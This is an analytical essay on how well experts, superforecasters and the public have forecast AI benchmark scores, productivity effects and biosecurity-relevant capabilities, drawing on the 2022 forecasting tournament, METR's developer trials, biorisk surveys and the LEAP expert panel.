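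| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

MATH and MMLU are the benchmarks from Steinhardt's contest, and QuALITY tests the comprehension of long texts. The experts here are specialists in AI.

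The first three percentages are presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the one AI systems reached. If so, a calibrated forecaster's figures would average 50% over many questions, since results would fall above and below the forecaster's median equally often. All eight figures in the table are below 50%, so both groups underestimated progress every time.

Bad luck could explain the experts' average of 24.6% more easily than the superforecasters' 9.7%. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 24.6% or lower about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or lower about 0.1% of the time. If the results were perfectly correlated, those chances would be about 25% and 10%. The superforecasters were probably biased towards slow progress, and the experts may have been too, but one large surprise affecting all four questions can't be ruled out for either group.

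If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities together shows that the experts gave about a 1 in 500 chance to all four happening, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000. The evidence would then favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. Someone who had thought the two sets of forecasts equally credible would now be more than 98% sure that the experts' were better.

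But the outcomes were not independent, since all four came from language models that were improving together. If any AI good enough for the Olympiad was certain to reach the three benchmark scores too, the chance of all four outcomes would equal the chance of the Olympiad result alone, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. The odds in favour of the experts would then be less than 4 to 1.

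The truth is probably between these extremes. If the correlation between outcomes were 0.3, four questions would provide about as much information as two independent ones, and the odds would shrink to about 9 to 1. This is only a rough guide because the real correlation is unknown.

The odds are probably lower still, because comparing the chances of a score "at least as high" exaggerates the difference between two forecasts that are both too low. A stricter comparison would use the probability density that each group gave to the exact result. If all the forecasts were bell curves of the same width, this would cut the odds from 65 to 1 to about 16 to 1 even if the outcomes were independent, and to about 4 to 1 with the correlation of 0.3. These odds still favor the experts, but a few more questions could easily reverse them.

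The expert figures may also come from very few people. Only five to nine AI experts answered some of the tournament's other AI questions, and medians from such small groups are unstable. For example, Hadshar reports that five AI experts in the tournament gave a median probability of 25% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in a later survey, their median was 5%.

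Forecasters also seem to have underestimated spending on AI training. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert $60 million. *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 commentary on Astral Codex Ten, cites a leaked estimate of $63 million for GPT-4. If the leak was accurate, spending had passed both medians a year early, though it exceeded the experts' median by only $3 million.

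### Accuracy across all subjects

The experts' lead on AI did not extend to the tournament as a whole. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field had nearly identical accuracy. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On a bell curve, that is the distance from the 50th percentile to about the 57th.

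The organisers also treated experts answering outside their own field as a separate group. If the range of 0.18 includes this group, it is consistent with Tetlock's earlier finding that political specialists forecast no better in their own field than elsewhere. Participants' accuracy scores in the tournament were almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risk of human extinction.

Superforecasters and experts were equally accurate on average, but superforecasters did worse on the four AI outcomes and came closer on the two climate technology questions for which the institute published medians. Because the average also covers subjects such as the price of hydrogen, it is little help to a policymaker choosing whom to ask about AI.

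The graduates were far less accurate than either group. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical graduate at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Combining forecasts did not create this gap, because the graduates were compared with the median participant's score, not with the score of the participants' median forecast.

This is strong evidence that the participants forecast better than educated laypeople did in a survey, but the institute's results give only one figure for the graduates across all subjects, so they don't directly test how well calibrated laypeople are on AI. The graduates could have done badly overall and still have been more accurate than the superforecasters on AI benchmarks, where anyone who expected very fast progress would have scored well. Laypeople surveyed in 2017 and 2018 did expect human-level AI sooner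 than researchers did, but they were a different sample, and their answers don't show what the graduates expected on MATH or MMLU in 2022.

### Simple rules and the median

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict that nothing would change and to predict that the current trend would continue. Tetlock's political experts had also lost to such rules, but the tournament's participants included people with proven forecasting records, who had months to work and prizes to win.

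The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the result partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, and others were about quantities that change slowly. A simple rule works well on both kinds, especially in a short test.

Suppose ten independent events each have a 2% chance of happening. A forecaster who gives each event 2% is perfectly calibrated, and the "no change" rule, which assigns 0%, is overconfident. But there is an 82% chance that none of the events will happen, in which case the rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster gets 0.0004. The forecaster scores better only if at least one event happens, because the rule then receives the maximum penalty for that event. A test with few resolved questions will usually end before any such event happens.

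Participants' failure to beat "no change" is weak evidence that they had no skill. Their loss to the trend rule is stronger evidence, because that rule allows for change. It suggests that, on slow-moving quantities, people adjusted the trend in ways that did not improve their forecasts.

Predicting "no change" worked very badly for AI benchmarks. If the MATH record had kept rising at the previous year's rate, it would have gone from 50.3% in June 2022 to 100% in the summer of 2023. Forecasters had good reason to expect the rise to slow as scores approached the maximum, but the trend still pointed to high scores, and the superforecasters gave only a 9.3% chance to the score that AI reached.

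The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, enough to move someone from the middle of the tournament to about the 84th percentile. Median forecasts did slightly better than predicting "no change", though the evidence for this is weak, and they did not beat the trend rule.

Taking the median improves a forecast only when people's errors cancel out. On the AI questions, both groups erred in the same direction, so taking the median of more participants could not have corrected the error. Pooling the two groups would only have moved the experts' forecasts towards the superforecasters' less accurate ones.

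### The climate forecasts and general caution

On the climate questions, both the experts and the superforecasters expected more progress in green technology than there was. This is evidence against the idea that these forecasters, and the superforecasters in particular, expect too little change in general.

| Quantity in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
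| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide captured by a factor of 32, and the experts by a factor of 60, so neither group always expected too little change. Raising all their estimates of technological progress in response to the AI results would have made the climate forecasts worse.

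Caution may still explain the difference between the groups. Superforecasters expected less technological change than experts did on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI but more accurate on climate. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters gave lower estimates than experts on most of the tournament's questions, and that the two groups disagreed most about AI.

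This pattern weakens the case that the AI experts did better because they understood AI. People who work on a technology may simply expect more from it. High forecasts did better for AI, which advanced quickly, than for carbon capture, which did not. If this tendency explains the results, the AI experts' forecasts would be too high in a period when AI progress slowed. Two climate quantities and four AI outcomes are too few to tell whether the AI experts had knowledge or only a bias that happened to match the results.

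### Why the superforecasters were further off on AI

Good forecasters often start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. For AI, that could mean the long record of failed predictions. In a written summary quoted by Hadshar, one team said that some members projected recent trends, while others pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions that had overlooked the difficulties. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, gave a similar account, quoted by Astral Codex Ten. He said many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Sceptics also recalled that the internet had done less for economic growth than people had predicted.

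These arguments mostly concerned human-level AI and apply less well to benchmarks, which have their own record of progress. Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, four months after the jump on MATH, and some teams discussed how often AI had reached milestones earlier than expected. According to one summary, Metaculus's median date for a weak form of general AI had moved six years closer that year. A forecaster who used the record of recent benchmarks as the base rate would have expected rapid gains. If base rates misled the superforecasters, they either used the wrong record or gave the right one too little weight.

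The disagreement about benchmarks was also smaller than the ratios in the table suggest. The tournament's report found little or no difference between the two groups' forecasts for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in 2030, and the superforecasters generally did not expect another "AI winter", a period when progress stalls. Small differences in a central forecast can produce large ratios at the edge of the distribution. If the forecasts were bell curves of equal width, the experts' central estimates for the four resolved outcomes would have been only half to four fifths of a standard deviation higher than the superforecasters', a gap that a mild preference for the long view could explain.

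The other explanation is that the superforecasters knew too little about AI. McCluskey's account suggests that the experts' advantage in knowledge was smaller than this implies. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He saw only a small part of the tournament, so he may have missed such people. But the organisers were looking for expertise in catastrophic risks, and someone can publish on the dangers of AI without being an expert in machine learning.

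The experts also differed from the superforecasters in ways unrelated to technical knowledge. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about advanced AI is common in that movement. Someone who expected fast progress because their friends did would have scored well on these questions without being able to explain how a language model works.

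Forecasts by experts from other fields provide a partial test of whether knowledge of AI explains the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. If it does, biologists and nuclear specialists should have answered more like the superforecasters. Participants forecast when an AI system would meet a demanding set of conditions, including passing a two-hour Turing test with a questioner trying to expose it. They also forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

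| Question | AI experts | All experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the advanced AI system | 2046 | 2046 | 2060 |
| AGI by 2030, according to Bostrom | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| AGI by 2050, according to Bostrom | 46% | 45.5% | 20.5% |
| AGI by 2100, according to Bostrom | 87% | 85% | 74.8% |

On the long-range questions, AI experts and experts as a whole gave almost the same answers, while superforecasters gave different ones. More than half of the experts who answered came from other fields, so knowledge of AI is unlikely to be the main reason experts and superforecasters differed. A shared outlook among people who study catastrophic risks is a more likely explanation. In the survey after the tournament, AI experts gave AGI by 2070 a 20% chance, compared with 25% from all experts and 13% from superforecasters.

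For 2030, however, the AI experts' median forecast for AGI was three times that of all experts, as one would expect if people closer to the field had seen something in recent progress that others had missed. The four resolved outcomes were also short-range, so knowledge may have helped more with them than with dates decades away. But the AI experts' figures for AGI come from only five people. Scores for experts from other fields on the four AI outcomes would be a better test. If those experts did as well as the AI specialists, technical knowledge could not have been what mattered.

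The mixed teams gave the AI experts a chance to pass on whatever they knew, but this mostly did not happen. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly. They asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more, but he wanted to argue about a few central points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. One colleague thought that AI could not understand causality, and McCluskey persuaded him otherwise by pointing him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He could not get most of the sceptics to look closely enough at recent progress. In 2022, before ChatGPT, he also had less evidence that he could put into words.

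Neither explanation is enough by itself. The superforecasters' arguments show that many of them distrusted predictions of rapid progress, and better knowledge of the field might have corrected this. But the experts' advantage seems to have come at least partly from what they already believed about AI, and they too underestimated all four results.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he has, the result will favour the AI experts' forecast of 9% over the superforecasters' 1% by odds of 9 to 1, but if he has not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

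## Expert forecasts of AI's effects, checked by experiment

All four AI results from the 2022 tournament were scores on tests or in competitions, which don't measure whether AI helps the people who use it. Researchers can test that by experiment. In two 2025 studies, researchers measured outcomes that experts had forecast, and the experts erred in opposite directions. In one, experts expected AI to make software developers much faster, but it slowed them down. In the other, experts expected AI to take years to match top virologists on a test, but it did so within months.

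### METR's trial of experienced developers

Between February and June 2025, the testing organisation METR ran a randomised trial with 16 open-source software developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. They estimated how long each task would take with AI and without it.

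A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They didn't have to use AI if they didn't expect it to help.

While the trial was running, METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The economists were mostly academics and doctoral students from leading universities. The machine-learning experts came from leading universities and the companies that build the most advanced models.

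| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured increase in time runs from 2% to 39%. Even its lower end is 26 percentage points from the developers' forecast and about 40 from the experts', so chance variation in the trial can't explain the errors. Times taken from screen recordings showed much the same slowdown as the times developers reported.

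Knowledge of AI made no visible difference, since the machine-learning experts' average forecast was within a point of the economists'. The developers, who knew the tasks and the code, came closest but still predicted an effect in the wrong direction.

The experts' forecasts were reasonable given earlier research. In two experiments that Becker and colleagues review, developers had finished their tasks 21% and 56% faster with AI. But those tasks were artificial. One was to write a very basic web server, and AI models had probably been trained on many examples of these. The projects in METR's trial averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew them well, so AI could help them less. The experts had a description of the projects and could have allowed for this.

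They also had little money at stake. METR offered most of them up to $50, reduced by the square of their error. Someone who predicted 39% less time would still have received about $18, and someone who predicted no effect would have received about $49.

The recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that the developers overestimated AI, because people who believe a tool is saving them time will keep using it when it isn't.

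### Why the developers did not notice

The developers' estimate after the trial was almost as wrong as their forecast before it. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never learned how long it would have taken the other way. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for speed. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor.

The developers were much better at judging individual tasks. Their forecast times correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. The slowdown shrank steadily as the time savings they had predicted grew, and AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had expected it to save at least a third of the time. So they had some ability to tell where AI would help more, but they misjudged its overall effect.

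The trial shows that the experts overestimated AI's benefit in this setting, but it can't show whether they were overconfident. Each gave a single number without a range, so an expert who predicted 38% may have been almost certain of a gain or may have thought a slowdown quite possible. All 88 experts also forecast the same outcome, probably based on the same earlier experiments, so their shared error is little more evidence of a general tendency to overestimate than one wrong forecast would be.

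### The 2026 follow-up

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported that these ten now took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

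METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most were often missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. It therefore regarded the data as very weak evidence of how much the gain had grown, and planned to change the study's design.

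The experts were wrong about the early-2025 tools they were asked about, but the follow-up makes their forecasts look more reasonable. A saving of 38% is at the edge of the new interval for the ten returning developers, so the experts may have been right about where AI was heading but a year or so too early.

Developers again seem to have known which tasks suited AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial time saving. The largest estimate for any one developer was 25%, which is probably too high because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually inflated by chance.

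### Perceived gains in 2026

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent said that AI had made their work three times as fast. The median answers to three questions about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times the value without AI. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some minor tasks so quick that people do them when they would otherwise have skipped them. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of days, even though the display matters little to the project.

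On one of the value questions, respondents also gave estimates for the past and future. They put the multiple at 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. March 2025 fell during the first trial, when the developers thought they were saving time but were losing it. The survey respondents did different work and were estimating value rather than time, so the trial doesn't prove them wrong, but it does show that such estimates can show a gain where there was a loss.

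METR had doubts about the answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, though its staff and their contacts responded at much higher rates. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, or overcorrected. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. If METR repeats the survey in 2027, it can check whether perceived gains have grown as respondents expected, which is much easier than checking whether the gains are real.

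### The virology forecasts

The opposite error appeared in a survey of biological risks by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament. The survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, included 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. Unlike the machine-learning experts in METR's trial, they had no special reason to know how fast AI was improving.

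Survey respondents estimated when an AI model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to solve problems that arise in experiments. The median respondent expected this to happen after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match a group of top virologists. The median forecast was therefore more than five years too late.

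The threshold depended on the virologists' score as well as the model's. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that respondents made their forecasts before the two scores were compared. They may therefore have overestimated the virologists, underestimated AI, or both.

A forecaster whose median date was after 2030 could still have given the result a 10% chance of arriving by spring 2025. The institute asked about thirteen possible AI capabilities. If each had an independent 10% chance of arriving that early, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one did, so one early success would not be surprising. But the institute ran this comparison because the experts had linked the result to a large increase in risk, not because AI had passed the test. That makes the miss more informative than if someone had searched all thirteen forecasts for an error.

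As in METR's trial, many people made the same error about one result. Their median date shows the direction of their error, but not how wide each person's range was or whether it was too narrow.

### Risk estimates before and after the result

The experts also estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI would match the top team of virologists by early 2026. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

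Both figures came from the same survey, though news accounts could easily present them as estimates made before and after the o3 result. The 1.5% is the experts' prediction of what they would think if AI reached the threshold, and nobody asked them again after it did.

A person's overall risk estimate should be the average of the risk with the AI result and the risk without it, weighted by how likely the result is. If the risk with the result is 1.5%, an overall risk of 0.3% implies at most a 20% chance of the result by early 2026, because the risk without it cannot be below zero. That fits the late dates the experts gave, although group medians need not follow this rule exactly. By the experts' own reasoning, the news of April 2025 should have raised their risk estimate fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%.

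A later survey suggests that the experts in the first survey may have overestimated how much a test result would change their minds. After August 2025, when the o3 result was already public, the institute asked 77 people a similar question about 2028, and their median was again 0.3%. The comparison is weak because these were different people, some of them may not have known about the result, and their question covered a slightly broader event that included outbreaks causing a trillion dollars of damage.

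In another scenario, where AI had given half of all non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill, the median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies and laboratory suppliers also adopted strict safeguards. None of these estimates can be usefully scored, because 2028 passing without such an epidemic is only 1.01 times as likely if the risk is 0.3% as it is if the risk is 1.5%.

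### A trial with novices

The 77 people in the later survey also forecast the result of an experiment by the nonprofit Active Site, which was testing whether language models helped novices with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that leading models already beat experts on some biology benchmarks, but that these benchmarks don't measure manual skill or the difficulty novices may have in getting good answers from a model. The trial had 153 participants and lasted eight weeks. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use several language models.

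In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the results with forecasts by 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The figures are the share of novices who completed all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
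| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Four of the 77 novices with AI succeeded, compared with five of the 76 in the other group, a difference well within what chance could produce. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it is still strong evidence against the forecasts. If the true success rate with AI were 16%, the closest of the forecasts, four or fewer successes would occur about 0.4% of the time.

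Superforecasters came closest to the results and virologists were furthest away, although the samples were small and none of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. The virologists' main mistake was to expect 30% of novices to succeed without any AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. Judging by the medians, however, they were the least wrong about how much AI would multiply the success rate. They expected a factor of about 1.3, while the superforecasters expected the rate to double and the whole sample expected slightly more than that.

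Unlike METR, Parry and colleagues asked for ranges, which they scored on twelve questions using a rule that rewards accurate and informative forecasts. Of the 15 best forecasters, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. These scored ranges are better evidence about individual forecasters than a single number would be, but twelve questions about the same novices can't show whether anyone is well calibrated in general.

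Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median estimate of the epidemic risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%; 26 people lowered their estimates and nine raised them. They now expected that if someone repeated the trial, 7% of novices with AI would succeed using 2026 models and 11% using 2030 models.

### Test performance and practical benefit

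The three cases suggest that experts underestimate how well AI will do on tests but overestimate how much it will help people. The two biology surveys are the closest comparison, since both asked biosecurity experts about AI in the same field at around the same time. An expert who made both errors must have overestimated how much an AI with a high test score would help people in practice. But the surveys were separate, and neither shows that any one person made both errors.

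Forecasters underestimated AI scores on the MATH benchmark in 2021 and 2022, but their median benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. They have also sometimes underestimated effects outside tests, such as AI companies' revenue and OpenAI's risk level for weapons in 2025. Revenue is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because it measures what customers pay and not what they gain.

More direct evidence against the hypothesis comes from software in 2026. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if a line of code is worth as much as before, coding tools alone must have more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. Others at METR disagree. Epoch AI studied the public code of OpenAI's coding tool Codex and found that on a small but growing share of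 days, one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

Both findings are based on the amount of code written, which can grow without any gain in useful work. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote about 47% more code per hour of forecast work, though that difference could be due to chance, and they still took longer to finish. An eightfold increase is harder to dismiss this way. If the gains at these companies are close to as large as Kwa thinks, an expert who learned from the 2025 trial to expect no gain from AI would now be underestimating its effect, where earlier forecasts had overestimated it.

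The choice of cases may also make the pattern look stronger than it is. METR studied experts working on code they knew well, and Active Site studied beginners doing manual work. These are two of the settings where a chatbot is least likely to help. Trials with surprising results also attract more attention than those that confirm expectations.

The superforecasters' success in the novice trial may reflect a general habit of caution rather than skill, since the same habit could explain why they underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask the same people to forecast a model's test score and its effect on users, and then measure both.

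## The monthly panel of experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked the same people about both AI's test scores and its use in everyday work. Members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answer five or six questions about once a month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. AI has already passed some of the levels the panel forecast and come close to passing others, years sooner than most members expected. But forecasts of slow change take longer to check, so the first results probably make the panel look less accurate than it is.

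### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. "AI expert" therefore has a broader meaning here than in the surveys of machine-learning researchers.

The institute wanted people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. It invited highly cited AI researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, people who had helped build leading models or worked for well-funded AI companies, and research staff at policy institutes. It also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, 12 of whom joined, and let experts recommend colleagues. The institute's own lists included about 4,000 people, about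 7% of whom completed a survey.

Those who joined differed from those who did not. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the institute's original list but 28% of respondents, while employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the list but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this, which barely changed the results. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as people's interest in AI forecasts.

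The institute invited 67 superforecasters through Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of forecasters with proven records, and 60 agreed to take part. Most of the roughly 1,400 lay respondents had put unusual effort into the institute's earlier studies. The institute recruited extra Republicans over 50 and extra people with only a high-school education, then weighted the answers to match the American population. The lay respondents still have more practice at forecasting than most of the public.

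All three groups answer the same questions in the same weeks, with the same background information, but their pay differs. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters receive $1,000, and lay respondents receive $8 per survey. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert and 29 for the median lay respondent. The institute also offers prizes for accuracy, which it measures with proper scoring rules.

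### Three percentiles instead of one number

For most quantities, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. For the share of American work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, the experts' median answers were 9%, 18% and 28%. Someone who gives those answers sees a one-in-four chance that the share will be below 9%, an even chance that it will be below 18%, and a one-in-four chance that it will be above 28%.

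If forecasters are well calibrated, half of all outcomes will fall between the outer two of their three percentiles, so the institute will be able to check their ranges as well as their central forecasts. However, the three percentiles give little information about how likely forecasters think extreme outcomes are. If the share reached 60%, for example, nobody could tell from them whether an expert had given that result a 5% chance or almost none.

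The work-hours question had an outdated starting point, like some questions in AI Digest's survey for 2025. The institute told panelists that the share had been 2%, but a later version of the same study implied about 4%. The median expert therefore predicted a ninefold rise from a figure that was probably too low. The same growth from the newer figure would give 37%.

### Experts expected more progress than the public

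In the first three surveys, experts expected faster progress than lay respondents on most questions, and a few results from the first, second and eighth surveys show how large the gap could be:

| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that involve AI, 2030 | 30% | 21% |
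| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI will matter at least as much as the printing press by 2040 | 32% | 22% |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2037 |

The figures are medians, except for the printing-press comparison, which is an average. The groups overlapped a good deal. A randomly chosen expert would forecast faster progress than a randomly chosen lay respondent about 58% of the time. On some questions there was no gap. For example, both groups expected AI to use about 7% of US electricity in 2030, up from about 1%.

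FrontierMath is the only row in the table for which later results already provide evidence. The record at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, so within months of the first survey AI was less than ten points from the lay respondents' median for 2030. That favours the experts' forecast, though the last problems on a benchmark may be much harder than the first.

Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts. In the first three surveys they generally expected slightly less progress than the experts did. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), they thought AI-discovered drugs would account for 45% of new-drug sales in 2040, nearly twice the experts' figure. In the eighth survey they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. The four kinds of expert rarely differed from each other by more than chance would explain, and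 economists gave much the same forecasts as people who build AI.

### Why the public now expects slower progress

The gap between experts and the public has reversed since 2017 and 2018, when laypeople expected human-level AI decades earlier than researchers did. The form of the questions may partly explain this. In 2018, people who had no idea could answer 50%, which made the milestone look close. LEAP's panelists often start from a known figure, such as 2% of work hours, and those with no idea will probably stay near it.

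Walsh's non-experts named earlier years than the experts did, whereas LEAP's lay respondents name later years than its experts for some milestones. Question format can't fully explain this difference. The two surveys also recruited their samples differently, and researchers have since moved their estimated date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more than a decade earlier.

Lay respondents might also have given low forecasts because they rushed or misunderstood the questions. Murphy and colleagues tested this by comparing lay respondents who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not. Neither group systematically expected more progress, so careless answers probably don't explain the gap with the experts. The test can't show whose AI forecasts will prove right, because people who forecast accurately on other subjects may not do so on AI. In the 2022 tournament,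 superforecasters had a better general record than the experts but were less accurate on AI.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

Experts disagreed with each other about as much as they doubted themselves. Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each expert's three percentiles and combined the distributions into one. If expert *i*'s distribution has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, the variance of the combined distribution is

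$$\overline{\sigma_i^2} + \mathrm{Var}(\mu_i)$$

The first term is the experts' average personal uncertainty, and the second is their disagreement. Across all questions that allowed ranges, personal uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement for 51%.

This split is a hint of overconfidence that needs no outcomes at all. When experts disagree, most of them must be some distance from the truth, wherever it lies. If the outcome is *y* and the average of the experts' means is $\bar{\mu}$, their squared errors average

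$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu_i) + (\bar{\mu} - y)^2$$

Over many questions, a calibrated expert's squared error should average $\sigma_i^2$. For calibrated experts, personal uncertainty must therefore be at least as large as disagreement, and larger if the group as a whole is ever wrong. Personal uncertainty is instead slightly smaller, at 49% compared with 51% for disagreement.

The shortfall is too small to mean much by itself, since it depends on the shape of the fitted curves and on how the questions are averaged. The more useful result is that the experts' ranges left almost no room for the whole group to be wrong in the same direction. On work hours in 2030, personal uncertainty made up 53% of the variation, and the combined distribution had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. If the experts are calibrated on questions like this, their average forecast should typically miss by only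 about 5 points, which would be impressive accuracy for a five-year forecast of a quantity that might grow ninefold.

### The first results

As of early December 2026, the institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores for the whole panel. It has commented on individual questions, and four can be judged, at least provisionally, from events so far.

| Question | Median forecast | Position so far |
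|---|---|---|
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem | Experts 20% by 2030; other groups similar | Solved by AI in September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| Longest METR time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | Superforecasters 2028, experts 2030, public 2033 | About level by July 2026 |

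### Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September of that year, the median expert on the panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve another by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

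The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Those with low forecasts argued that the problems needed new concepts that language models couldn't produce. They also pointed out that human mathematicians had solved only one of the problems in 25 years.

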